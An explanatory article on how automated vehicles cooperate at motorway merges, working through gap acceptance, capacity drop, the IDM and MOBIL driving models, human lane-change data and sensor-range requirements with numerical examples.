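# Decentralised cooperative merging by automated vehicles

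## What happens at a merge and what decentralised control means

In cooperative merging, several vehicles adjust their speed or lane so that one of them can enter a stream of traffic. On a motorway, this mostly happens where an entry ramp joins. An automated vehicle (AV) chooses its own speed and lane, and a connected AV also exchanges radio messages with other vehicles. AVs can either join the stream or make room for a vehicle that is joining. In decentralised cooperative merging, the vehicles arrange this among themselves, without a central computer directing them all.

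In an example from *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (Yan, König and Burgard, 2024), vehicle 2 is on the ramp of a dense motorway with two lanes in its direction, and its own lane is about to end. Vehicles 1 and 3 are in the nearest motorway lane, vehicle 1 ahead and vehicle 3 behind. The gap between the rear of vehicle 1 and the front of vehicle 3 is too short for vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 can move to the other lane, or vehicle 3 can slow down until the gap is long enough. Whichever of them makes room is the helper. Yan, König and Burgard trained simulated AVs to make room for one another in this way.

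### The road and the right of way

The ramp usually leads into an acceleration lane, which runs beside the mainline (the motorway lanes that ramp traffic joins) and ends after some distance. Vehicle 2 can cross over anywhere along it. Tang and Hu (2025), in *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates*, describe a trade-off in where to cross. A vehicle that crosses early is still slow, so the traffic behind it has to brake harder and the risk of a collision is higher. Crossing later gives it time to reach mainline speed and disturbs the traffic less, but leaves it less road in which to find a gap.

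*On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) reports that "rude" merges, in which mainline drivers refuse to give way, become more common near the end of the ramp. These drivers force the merging vehicle to crawl alongside them, sometimes almost at a standstill. A vehicle that waits for a better gap may therefore lose the speed it needs to merge.

Mainline traffic normally has priority over traffic from a ramp. Vehicle 3 may hold its speed and vehicle 1 may stay where it is, while vehicle 2 must avoid a conflict. If the mainline vehicles make room for it, they do so as a courtesy. The rules can be different at a lane drop, where a lane of the road itself ends and its traffic must join the next one. Drivers there often take turns. In the lane drop that Yan and colleagues simulated, four lanes narrow to two and then to one, and all have equal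 priority, so letting another vehicle in is the ordinary rule.

### Accepting or rejecting a gap

Traffic engineers describe the merging driver's decision with gap acceptance theory. The driver compares each gap with a critical gap, the shortest he or she would accept, and enters if the gap is longer. The critical gap is about 4 seconds for drivers turning into a road from a stop sign, according to *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024). That figure does not apply to a motorway, where the merging vehicle is already moving.

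On a motorway, the position of vehicle 2 divides the gap into a lead gap, up to vehicle 1, and a lag gap, back to vehicle 3. Tang and Hu derive a safe minimum for each from braking. Vehicle 3 needs its reaction time $\tau$ plus the time to brake from the mainline speed $v_u$ at its maximum deceleration $\alpha$. Vehicle 2, if it is an AV, needs only the time to brake from its own speed $v$, since they assign it no reaction time. The required headway, which is the time between the fronts of two successive mainline vehicles passing a point, is the sum:

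$$h = \tau + \frac{v_u}{\alpha} + \frac{v}{\alpha}$$

If mainline vehicles arrive independently at a rate of $q$ per hour, the chance that a headway is long enough is $e^{-qh/3600}$. Suppose the reaction time is 1 second, the mainline moves at 30 m/s, vehicle 2 has reached 24 m/s and both can brake at 6 m/s². Then $h$ is 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 seconds, and 19% of headways are long enough with 600 vehicles an hour in the target lane, 3.6% with 1,200 and 0.7% with 1,800.

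These numbers are too pessimistic for human drivers, because the formula leaves each vehicle room to brake to a standstill, which few people insist on. It also assumes that vehicles arrive independently, which they don't in dense traffic. Still, usable gaps disappear much faster than traffic grows. Tripling the flow in this example cuts the share of usable headways by a factor of 28.

Vehicles still merge in heavy traffic, partly because everyone is moving slowly. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the merging behavior patterns and evolutionary mechanism at freeway onramps*, extracted 813 merges from drone video of a congested ramp in China. The merging vehicles moved at 2.5 m/s on average, with about 6 metres to the vehicle ahead in the target lane and 15 metres to the one behind. These average distances are somewhat inflated because the researchers entered 130 metres wherever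 there was no neighbour. They note that drivers sometimes merge into gaps shorter than the critical gap, which the simple theory rules out.

The other reason is that other drivers help. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) cites an analysis of 433 lane changes near motorway exits in Shanghai, which found that in dense traffic a merging vehicle needs active cooperation from at least one follower in the target lane. Drivers seldom help by changing lanes themselves. In *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations*, Holley, D'sa and colleagues (2024) examined about 4,100 drivers in the position of vehicle 3 who had another lane beside them. Only 3.3% moved over (2.3% in the American recordings and 7.8% in the German ones). The study did not count lane changes by drivers in the position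 of vehicle 1, who have less reason to notice that anyone needs room.

### Why merges turn into bottlenecks

A merge squeezes the traffic of several lanes into fewer, so a queue forms when more vehicles arrive than the remaining lanes can carry. Once the queue forms, the road carries fewer vehicles per hour than it did just before, which engineers call the capacity drop. Hattori and Wada (2025), in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks*, measured it at a merge on the Hanshin Expressway in Osaka. Flow fell by about 8%, from 1,396 vehicles per hour before the breakdown to 1,283 afterwards. This measurement covers only one site during one hour. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, collected earlier studies from elsewhere, which found falls of between 3% and 18%.

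Most explanations attribute the capacity drop to slow acceleration. A vehicle that enters the mainline more slowly than the traffic leaves empty road ahead of it while it speeds up. In Hattori and Wada's model of a road that narrows from two lanes to one, cutting the maximum acceleration from 2 to 1 m/s² increases the capacity drop from 26% to 34%. The model covers both ramps and lane drops because, although the manoeuvres differ, at a large scale both are places where the number of lanes decreases.

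Han and colleagues add hesitation, which they studied by filming two busy road sections in Nanjing from drones and looking for vehicles that were late to speed up after braking. If such a vehicle is travelling at speed $v_0$ when the one ahead pulls away towards the free speed $v_f$, a delay of $\tau$ seconds leaves an extra $(v_f - v_0)\tau$ metres of empty road between them. One of the vehicles they traced was 3.5 seconds late. Where traffic recovers from 11 to 22 m/s, as it roughly did at their first site, that delay adds about 39 metres to the gap. At full flow on that road, each vehicle took up 36 metres, so the extra gap could have held about one more vehicle. In most of the five-minute periods they sampled at that site, between a fifth and a third of vehicles were late to speed up.

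Lane changes and sharp braking often trigger these delays. The two ways to make room for vehicle 2 are a lane change and a slowdown, so poorly executed cooperation could cause the loss it was meant to prevent. In Osaka, the queue formed at a flow below the capacity that Hattori and Wada estimated for the site. They suspect that it formed early because merging vehicles conflicted with mainline vehicles or were still slow. If so, how vehicles merge matters as well as how many there are, and good cooperation could help.

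### Degrees of central control

The oldest remedy is to control how many vehicles enter the motorway at once. A ramp signal, or ramp meter, is a traffic light on the ramp that releases vehicles one or a few at a time, more slowly when the motorway is full. Chicago installed the first in 1963. When Minnesota switched off all 433 of its meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for eight weeks in 2000, motorway capacity fell by 9% and crashes rose by 26%. However, *Merging Control Strategies of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles at Freeway On-Ramps* (Zhu, Easa and Gao, 2022) points out that such measures control traffic only in aggregate. A ramp signal can delay vehicle 2 by ten seconds, but it cannot open a gap between vehicles 1 and 3.

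Control of individual vehicles involves two decisions, which Zhu and colleagues call tactical and operational. The tactical decision sets the merging order and the gap each vehicle takes, and the operational decision sets each vehicle's acceleration from moment to moment. In a fully centralised system, every vehicle reports its position and speed to a computer, which makes both decisions and sends back instructions. The practical drawbacks, according to Yan and colleagues, include the cost of building and maintaining the equipment, limited bandwidth between vehicles and the control unit, and sensitivity to bad weather. Deshpande and Jankovic (2025), in *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles to Enhance Safety*, add that a central plan works poorly when a vehicle does not follow it, whether because of a fault or because a human is driving.

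A common compromise is for a roadside computer to set the merging order while the vehicles control their own driving. In *Decentralized On-Ramp Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), a local coordinator identifies the vehicles within radio range, puts them in order and broadcasts the result. Each AV then plans its own motion. The order is strictly first in, first out, so vehicles must reach the merging point in the sequence in which they entered the zone. *Decentralized Optimal Control in Multi-lane Merging for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar roadside unit that maintains the queues and "does not make control decisions".

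That is true of acceleration but overstates how decentralised the whole system is. If vehicle 3 entered the zone a moment before vehicle 2, the queue places vehicle 2 behind it, even if a slight slowdown by vehicle 3 would have let vehicle 2 in ahead with less trouble for everyone. The order of entry determines who gives way before any vehicle computes anything. Many systems called "decentralised" are decentralised only in this limited sense.

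Other designs need no roadside coordinator and rely on radio between the vehicles. *V2X-Assisted Distributed Computing and Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) starts from a single optimisation problem for the whole merge, as a central computer would, then splits it into parts that the vehicles solve by exchanging messages. The vehicles therefore still work towards one joint plan. Deshpande and Jankovic's design is more decentralised. Each vehicle computes its own speed together with a guess at what the others will do, and corrects the guess as it observes them. No merging order is set in advance. In one simulation, two ramp vehicles and two mainline vehicles approached almost level with each other and merged alternately. A first-in-first-out rule would have sent both mainline vehicles through between the two ramp vehicles.

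Vehicles at the far end of the range act only on what they sense. Vehicle 1 detects another vehicle on the ramp with its turn signal on, and either moves over or does not, without the two exchanging messages. Cars on sale already merge without direct coordination, as Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020) observed in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, and how long they take depends on how willing the human drivers around them are to help. Vehicle 2 most needs a helper in dense traffic, but the same survey treats merging as competitive when traffic is very dense, because road space becomes scarce. It treats merging in normal traffic as cooperative, since everyone wants to avoid a crash.

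Much of this research, whatever the degree of central control, assumes a mainline with a single lane, as do 34 of the 44 papers that Zhu and colleagues reviewed. On such a road, vehicle 1 cannot change lanes, so vehicles can cooperate only by changing speed.

### Policies, observations and rewards

A vehicle that decides for itself needs a policy, which is a rule that turns what it observes into an action. An engineer can write the policy by hand, or a computer can find one by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to raise a numerical score called the reward. In Yan and colleagues' system, an AV observes the vehicles within its sensing range, including their positions, speeds and turn signals. Once a second it picks one of six actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, or aim for one of four speeds between zero and the limit. The reward depends on how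 many vehicles leave the road section and how long they took, so it rises when vehicle 2 gets through as well as when vehicle 1 does. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

Once trained, each of these AVs acts on its own observation and exchanges no information with the others. Their training is not fully decentralised, however, because it uses a second neural network that estimates future reward and receives the state of every vehicle on the simulated road.

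## How much room a slowdown or a lane change makes

Suppose every vehicle in the example is 5 m long, drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and keeps a gap of 30 m, which is a time gap of 1.2 seconds. Vehicle 2 has reached the same speed on the ramp. For every vehicle to keep a 30 m gap after the merge, vehicle 2 needs 30 m ahead, 5 m for itself and 30 m behind, or 65 m in total. Vehicles 1 and 3 are only 30 m apart, so another 35 m is needed.

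One vehicle and its gap take up exactly 35 m of road at this speed. When every gap in a lane is already as short as the drivers want, another vehicle can fit only if the vehicles behind fall back or a vehicle leaves for another lane.

### Slowing down

Vehicle 3 could brake at 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds, which brings it down to 20 m/s, hold that speed for 4.5 seconds, and return to 25 m/s at 2 m/s² in another 2.5 seconds. Vehicle 1 pulls away from it by 6.25 m during the braking, 22.5 m during the hold and 6.25 m during the return. That makes 35 m in 9.5 seconds. In general, a vehicle that slows by $\Delta v$, brakes and accelerates at the same rate $r$ and holds the lower speed for $t_h$ seconds opens an extra

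$$\Delta s = \Delta v \, t_h + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{r}$$

A gentler slowdown of 2.5 m/s takes 15 seconds to open the same 35 m. A deeper one saves little time. The quickest option at 2 m/s², braking to 16.6 m/s and immediately speeding up again, still takes 8.4 seconds.

Vehicle 3 covers about 200 m during the 9.5-second manoeuvre, which is the full length of the acceleration lane in a Gothenburg simulation from *Cooperative merging strategy between connected autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic* (Andreotti, Selpi and Aramrattana, 2022). On a ramp like that, vehicle 3 would have to notice vehicle 2 and start the manoeuvre before vehicle 2 reaches the acceleration lane.

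The return to speed may also take longer than the braking. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give typical values for different drivers. A normal car driver brakes comfortably at 2 m/s² but accelerates at no more than 1.4 m/s², and less as the speed rises. At 1 m/s², regaining 5 m/s takes 5 seconds and the whole manoeuvre almost 11. A truck, with a maximum of 0.7 m/s², needs more than 7 seconds to regain the same speed.

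However vehicle 3 makes room, it ends up 35 m behind where it would have been, which at 25 m/s is a delay of 1.4 seconds. If the vehicle behind it was also following at 30 m, that vehicle must fall back by 35 m too, and so must the next. The full delay passes from vehicle to vehicle until it reaches one with slack, meaning a longer gap than it needs. A follower with a 50 m gap can absorb 20 m and loses only 0.6 seconds. If vehicle 3 and the 19 vehicles behind it have no slack, vehicle 2's entry delays them by a total of 28 seconds.

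This arithmetic assumes that each follower slows down no more than necessary. Kesting and colleagues describe how, in dense traffic, each driver tends to brake a little harder than the one ahead, because it takes time to respond and then more distance to recover. The dip in speed deepens as it travels backwards, and vehicles some way upstream may come to a standstill. The resulting stop-and-go wave moves against the traffic at about 15 km/h. Treiber and Kesting (2010) point out in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* that the driver who started the wave escapes the consequences and probably never learns of them, since the breakdown takes several minutes to develop. A helper that judges a slowdown by its own 1.4 seconds may therefore badly underestimate the effect on the traffic behind it.

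Vehicle 2 could also enter before the gap reaches the full 65 m. If it accepts 15 m on either side, it needs 35 m in all, and vehicle 3 can open the extra 5 m in about 3 seconds. Vehicles 2 and 3 drop back to 30 m gaps after the merge. Vehicle 3 and its followers still lose 1.4 seconds each, but later. For a few seconds, the time gap is 0.6 seconds, shorter than the human reaction time of about 1 second. Two AVs that react faster might accept that, but a human driver in vehicle 3 might brake hard.

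### Moving over

If vehicle 1 moves to the next lane, it leaves a 65 m gap, made up of its own 5 m length and the 30 m gaps in front of and behind it. Vehicle 2 has the gap it needs as soon as vehicle 1 has crossed the line, and no vehicle in the outer lane has to slow down. If vehicle 3 moves over instead of braking, 65 m also opens between vehicle 1 and the vehicle behind vehicle 3.

Vehicle 2 still has to move forward or back to use this room. If it is level with the middle of the original gap, with 12.5 m to vehicle 1 and 12.5 m to vehicle 3, it must move up 17.5 m to take vehicle 1's place or fall back the same distance to take vehicle 3's. Either move takes about 6 seconds at 2 m/s², or less if vehicle 2 has already begun to line up. A ramp vehicle that is still below mainline speed can fall back more easily than it can move up, so it gains more if vehicle 3 leaves the lane than if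 vehicle 1 does.

Vehicle 1 also needs a 65 m gap in the lane it enters. If that lane is as full as the one it left, a vehicle there must widen its gap by 35 m, and the same 1.4-second delay passes back through that lane instead. If the lane already has a 65 m gap, there is no delay. For a smaller gap of $G$ metres, the new follower loses $(65 - G)/25$ seconds, so a 50 m gap leaves a delay of 0.6 seconds.

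These calculations assume that both lanes move at the same speed. They compare the traffic before and after, and leave out the braking in between. Simulators need a rule for what each driver does at every moment.

### A model of following: the Intelligent Driver Model

Most simulations of merging describe human-driven vehicles, and often AVs too, with a car-following model, a formula for how a driver accelerates behind another vehicle. One of the most common is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is how much faster it is going than that vehicle:

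$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first two terms in the brackets describe a driver on an empty road, who accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off near the desired speed $v_0$. The last term describes braking, which gets stronger as the gap $s$ shrinks below the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance $s_0$ at standstill, a distance $vT$ for the desired time gap $T$, and a term for closing speed that depends on the comfortable deceleration $b$. In ordinary situations this closing-speed term keeps the braking near $b$. In an emergency the modelled driver brakes harder than physically necessary, which brings the situation back under control and prevents collisions.

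For a normal car driver, Kesting and colleagues use $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $T$ = 1.5 s, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s². With these values, drivers in steady traffic at 25 m/s keep gaps of 48 m. Their aggressive driver keeps 29 m, so the 30 m gaps in the running example are tight. The normal driver would keep 30 m if $T$ were reduced to 0.91 s, but the actual time gap would then be 1.2 s. Treiber and Kesting list this mismatch between $T$ and the actual time gap near the desired speed as one of the model's two minor flaws.

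The other flaw, which matters more at a merge, is that IDM drivers overreact when someone cuts in closely. If vehicle 2 moves into the middle of the 30 m gap, 12.5 m ahead of vehicle 3 and at the same speed, the formula (with $T$ = 0.91) makes vehicle 3 brake at 4.6 m/s², compared with only 2 m/s² for the planned slowdown. Real drivers often tolerate a short gap for a while if it isn't closing, so a simulation with the plain IDM can make tight merges look more disruptive than they are.

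In the plain model, vehicle 3 follows vehicle 1 and ignores vehicle 2 on the ramp until it enters vehicle 3's lane. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019) adds a cooperation level $c$ between 0 and 1. Vehicle 3 estimates how long it and vehicle 2 will each take to reach the merge point. If vehicle 2's time is less than $c$ times vehicle 3's, vehicle 3 treats vehicle 2 as the vehicle ahead and makes room for it.

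In this model, a driver who is only slightly reluctant to yield reacts late and hard. In the running example, the front of vehicle 2 is 17.5 m ahead of the front of vehicle 3. With $c = 0.8$, vehicle 3 would respond only when vehicle 2 was 70 m from the merge point, less than 3 seconds away. To begin the gentle slowdown 9.5 seconds ahead, it would need a $c$ above 0.93.

Few studies check such behaviour against recordings. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) reviews the model's use in merging research and finds that most studies use it as passive background traffic, without calibrating it for close interactions between drivers. Estimates of how human drivers respond to a cooperative AV therefore have the same weakness.

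### A rule for changing lanes: MOBIL

MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", uses a car-following model such as the IDM to decide whether a driver changes lanes. The model supplies each affected vehicle's acceleration now, $a$, and its acceleration if the change took place, $\tilde{a}$. A lane change must pass two tests. The safety test protects the new follower $n$, the vehicle that would be behind in the target lane:

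$$\tilde{a}_n \geq -b_{\text{safe}}$$

Kesting and colleagues set the limit $b_{\text{safe}}$ at about 4 m/s². The incentive test weighs the gain of the vehicle changing lanes, $c$, against the effect on the new follower and on the old follower $o$, the vehicle behind it in its present lane:

$$\tilde{a}_c - a_c + p\,\left(\tilde{a}_n - a_n + \tilde{a}_o - a_o\right) > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the driver gives to the followers' accelerations. At $p = 0$ the driver is selfish, and at $p = 1$ a follower's acceleration matters as much as the driver's own. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

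If vehicle 1 has the IDM values above and a threshold of 0.2 m/s², and the next lane also moves at 25 m/s, the new follower must be at least 13 m behind to pass the safety test. If the next lane is 5 m/s faster, the minimum rises to 41 m because the follower would be closing in. Entering the middle of a 65 m gap leaves 30 m behind vehicle 1, which passes comfortably when the lanes move at the same speed. With the faster lane, the follower would have to brake at 8 m/s², so vehicle 1 would have to speed up first or wait for a longer gap.

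The table gives the accelerations for the incentive test, in m/s², if the next lane has the same speed and a gap of 65 m.

| Vehicle | Vehicle 1 stays | Vehicle 1 moves over | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New follower in the next lane | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Vehicle 3, if vehicle 1's place stays empty | 0 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Vehicle 3, if vehicle 2 takes the place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
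| Vehicle 2, 150 m before its lane ends | −1.83 | 0 | +1.83 |

The standard rule covers only vehicle 1, the new follower and vehicle 3. It leaves out vehicle 2 because vehicle 2 is not yet behind anybody in either lane, and it assumes that vehicle 1's place stays empty. Vehicle 1 gains nothing, and the new follower loses as much as vehicle 3 gains. The total is zero for any politeness factor, so vehicle 1 stays in its lane.

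A designer can add vehicle 2 as another neighbour. Kesting and colleagues model a red light as a standing vehicle, and the end of the acceleration lane can be modelled the same way. With 150 m left, vehicle 2 is then braking at 1.83 m/s², and it could stop braking if it took vehicle 1's place. The neighbours' combined gain becomes 1.83 − 0.75 = 1.08 m/s², and vehicle 1 moves over if its politeness factor is above 0.19. Kesting and colleagues found that values around 0.2 produce realistic lane changes, so a vehicle with a typical politeness factor would only just move over.

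However, vehicle 1 changes lanes late. With 200 m left, vehicle 2 is braking at only 0.6 m/s², less than the new follower would lose, so vehicle 1 stays in its lane whatever its politeness $p$. Even with $p = 1$, it waits until vehicle 2 is within about 180 m of the end. The rule compares accelerations at a single moment, and vehicle 2's situation barely affects that comparison until it has begun to brake. Treiber and Kesting left out the earlier stages of planning a lane change to keep the model simple. To make room in good time, an AV needs to forecast where vehicle 2 will be several seconds later.

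Politeness can also benefit a vehicle behind. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* gives the example of a pushy driver who gets a slower driver ahead to move out of the way, because the slower driver's rule includes the gain to the driver behind. For AVs, *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which a high politeness factor improved both safety and traffic flow on roads shared with human drivers.

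### What human drivers do

The 3.3% lane-change rate for drivers in vehicle 3's position comes from about 40 hours of recordings. Holley and colleagues took 26.7 hours from HOMER, their lidar recordings from American ramps, and 13.7 hours from exiD, which covers German motorway entries and exits.

The percentage depends on which drivers the study counted. It included a driver only after they had spent more than 5 seconds within 60 m of the merging vehicle. If another vehicle was behind the driver in the next lane at any point, only the time with that vehicle present counted. The study therefore missed drivers who saw the ramp traffic early and moved over well ahead of it, and those who moved within the first few seconds. But the selection did not separate drivers who moved to help from those who wanted to overtake. It also did not require a usable gap in the next lane, so many of the 97%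 who stayed may have been unable to change lanes.

Holley and colleagues fitted MOBIL to these drivers, and it did poorly. With a single set of parameters, it correctly predicted 92% of the drivers who stayed in their lane but only 20% of those who changed lanes, in data held back from the fitting. Its overall accuracy was 89%, lower than the 97% achieved by predicting that no one changes lanes. Fitting the lane changers separately gave 85% accuracy, but with a politeness factor of −2.18. The negative value more likely compensates for something missing from the rule than shows that these drivers changed lanes because it slowed others down. The researchers suggest that the model's inputs leave out relevant factors, or that drivers in similar situations decide differently.

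A lane change may still be a good choice for an AV. The recordings show how often drivers moved over, but Holley and colleagues did not compare the delay when drivers changed lanes with the delay when they stayed. A human driver has to check a mirror and a blind spot, judge the speed of the next lane and guess what the merging driver intends, all within a few seconds. Braking slightly, or doing nothing, is easier. An AV that continuously tracks the vehicles around it has less reason to avoid a lane change. Given the low figure for human drivers, an AV on the ramp should not assume in its forecasts that one will change lanes for it.

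### Many merges an hour

A lane change makes room for one merging vehicle if the next lane has space. Over an hour of heavy traffic, the lanes affect each other. Zhu, Tasic and Qu (2022) modelled this interaction on a motorway with two lanes in one direction in *Flow-level Coordination of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles in Multilane Freeway Ramp Merging*. In their model, a control centre stops ramp vehicles at a waiting point until a group has gathered. It then tells one vehicle in the outer lane to slow down and releases the group as a platoon into the gap that forms. Vehicles behind the slowing one may move to the inner lane, but inner-lane vehicles may not move out and fill the gap.

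The model combines both manoeuvres. The slowdown makes the gap, and the lane changes thin out the traffic that has to slow down. If each lane carries $q_m$ vehicles an hour and the inner lane could carry $C$, the flow left in the outer lane is

$$q_O = q_m - \rho\,(C - q_m)$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the inner lane's spare capacity that the lane changers use. With 2,000 vehicles an hour in each lane, raising the share from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the maximum ramp flow from 551 to 690 vehicles an hour, a gain of 25%. With no lane changes at all, the model finds no workable plan for a ramp flow of 500. At a share of 0.1 it needs platoons of 17 vehicles and a slowdown that begins 1.3 km before the merging point. At a share of 1, platoons of 8 and a distance of 765 m are enough.

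The gain requires many lane changes. The model's formula for the time between vehicles implies that a lane can carry about 3,350 vehicles an hour at 120 km/h, so the spare capacity at a flow of 2,000 is about 1,350. Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore means roughly 800 more lane changes an hour for 139 more ramp vehicles, or almost six for each. Lane changes in this model only help the disturbance from each slowdown clear sooner, so that the next platoon can go, and don't make room for a particular vehicle at a particular place. A vehicle 1 that moves over just where vehicle 2 needs the space should help more, provided that it finds a gap.

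Other assumptions also limit how far the result applies to decentralised merging. Every vehicle is automated and in contact with the control centre. The share $\rho$ is an input, so the model does not determine which vehicles change lanes or whether they can. The model minimises the delay to the ramp vehicles and the slowed vehicles in the outer lane, but does not count delay to traffic in the inner lane. At a share of 0.8, the inner lane would carry nearly 3,100 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds. In the running example, where traffic is already tight, there is one every 1.4 seconds. Zhu, Tasic and Qu warn that too many lane changes could overload the inner lane.

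### When each manoeuvre is the better choice

Published designs differ on whether to try a slowdown or a lane change first. Under Andreotti and colleagues' rule, a connected AV on the mainline moves to the middle lane if it can. If it cannot, it and the merging vehicle adjust their speeds and choose the merging order that requires the smaller acceleration.

In *Game theoretic lane change strategy for cooperative vehicles under perfect information*, Ladino and Wang (2021) instead minimise the total cost across all the vehicles involved. In their example, a mainline vehicle in the position of vehicle 3 travels at 30 m/s and a merging vehicle at 25 m/s. If the merging vehicle is 5 m ahead, the best plan is for the mainline vehicle to stay in its lane and pass, and for the merging vehicle to wait 7 seconds and enter behind it. If the merging vehicle is 15 m ahead, passing is no longer safe, and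 the mainline vehicle should change lanes immediately.

A difference of 10 m reverses the decision, but different weights might also reverse it. Ladino and Wang penalise each time step outside the preferred lane as heavily as driving 25 m/s below the desired speed, so their method chooses a courtesy lane change only when the alternative is unsafe. Their example still shows that vehicle 2 sometimes does best to let vehicle 3 go by, with no helper.

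If everyone's time counts equally, whether a slowdown or a lane change causes less total delay depends mainly on the slack in each lane. Suppose ten vehicles follow closely behind vehicle 3. A slowdown then delays eleven vehicles by 1.4 seconds each, or about 15 seconds in total. A lane change by vehicle 1 causes 3 seconds of delay if the next lane has a 50 m gap and the delay there reaches five vehicles before it is absorbed. If the next lane is full and there is a long gap just behind vehicle 3, the slowdown causes less delay. It is also safer when the next lane is much faster, since a new follower closing at 5 m/s needs three times the distance.

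A truck in vehicle 3's position is slow to regain its speed, which favours a lane change by vehicle 1. Opening the full 35 m gap by comfortable braking takes more than 8 seconds, so a helper that detects vehicle 2 with less time than that before the merge must change lanes, brake harder or leave vehicle 2 a shorter gap.

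## What each vehicle can see

A helper can choose between braking and moving over only if it learns early enough that vehicle 2 is coming. Four problems can keep it from getting the information it needs. Vehicle 2 may be beyond the range of the helper's sensors, which is the only one of the four that longer-range sensors help with. Vehicle 2 may be close but hidden behind a noise barrier or a truck. The helper may see every vehicle clearly and still not know where the drivers are going or whether they will yield. The position or speed it measures may also be wrong or out of date.

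### Range

A helper needs a detection range of roughly its closing speed multiplied by the time its manoeuvre takes. If vehicle 3 drives at 25 m/s and vehicle 2 is still doing 15 m/s on the ramp, vehicle 3 closes at 10 m/s. With a range of 50 m, it detects vehicle 2 five seconds before drawing level, and with 100 m, ten seconds before. The slowdown that opens 35 m takes 9.5 seconds, so vehicle 3 needs at least 95 m. A range of 100 m leaves it half a second to recognise vehicle 2 and decide. The gentler 15-second slowdown needs 150 m.

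These distances are conservative because they assume that neither vehicle changes speed. If vehicle 2 accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches 25 m/s after 5 seconds, and vehicle 3 gains only 25 m on it. If vehicle 2 is a truck that accelerates at 0.7 m/s², it needs 14 seconds, and vehicle 3 gains 71 m. When vehicle 3 detects vehicle 2, it doesn't know how hard vehicle 2 will accelerate.

Regulators set sensing range for a different purpose, stopping in time. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car within its lane without the driver's input. It requires a forward range of at least 75 m for systems that drive at up to 90 km/h, and 150 m for those that drive at up to 130 km/h. A car at 90 km/h can travel for half a second and then brake to a standstill at 5 m/s² within 75 m. But that range gives vehicle 3 only 7.5 seconds' notice of a ramp vehicle that is 10 m/s slower, so a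 car can meet the standard and still detect vehicle 2 too late for the full slowdown. To the sides, the sensors must cover the neighbouring lanes, or 9 m if the system can change lanes, so they need not cover a ramp that is still separated from the road by a wide verge.

Vehicle 1 has to look backwards, because a faster vehicle may be coming up in the lane it wants to enter. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations body that writes vehicle standards, sets a limit for systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. The approaching vehicle must be able to stay at least one second's travel behind without braking harder than 3 m/s². Its braking counts from 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, provided that the system has had it fully in view for the second before. If vehicle 1 drives at $v$ and the other vehicle is faster by $\Delta v$, the distance between them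 at the start must be at least

$$D = 0.4\,\Delta v + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2 \times 3} + 1.0\,v$$

With vehicle 1 at 25 m/s, this comes to 31 m for a vehicle approaching at 30 m/s and 46 m for one at 35 m/s. Vehicle 1 must normally also signal for 3 seconds before it crosses the line, and the faster vehicle closes another 30 m in that time. Vehicle 1 therefore has to detect the faster vehicle 76 m away to know before signalling that the lane change will be possible.

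If vehicle 1 detects nobody, it must assume that a vehicle is just beyond its rearward range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. Where the limit is 130 km/h, it therefore needs a range of 50 m. The United Nations requires systems that drive by themselves to assume that the unseen vehicle is travelling 30 km/h above the limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. The same formula then gives a range of 96 m, almost double.

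### Blocked lines of sight

Range matters much less when the vehicles travel at equal speeds. A ramp vehicle beside the gap stays beside it, and the whole running example fits within 50 m. Doubling the range would let vehicle 3 see more of the traffic around the merge, but it would not help vehicle 3 detect vehicle 2 any sooner if something is blocking its view.

If a noise barrier hides the ramp until the start of a 200 m acceleration lane, vehicle 3 cannot see vehicle 2 until it enters that lane, whatever the range of vehicle 3's sensors. At 25 m/s, vehicle 2 reaches the end of the lane 8 seconds later. The full slowdown takes 9.5 seconds, so the barrier would have to end 38 m earlier to leave enough time.

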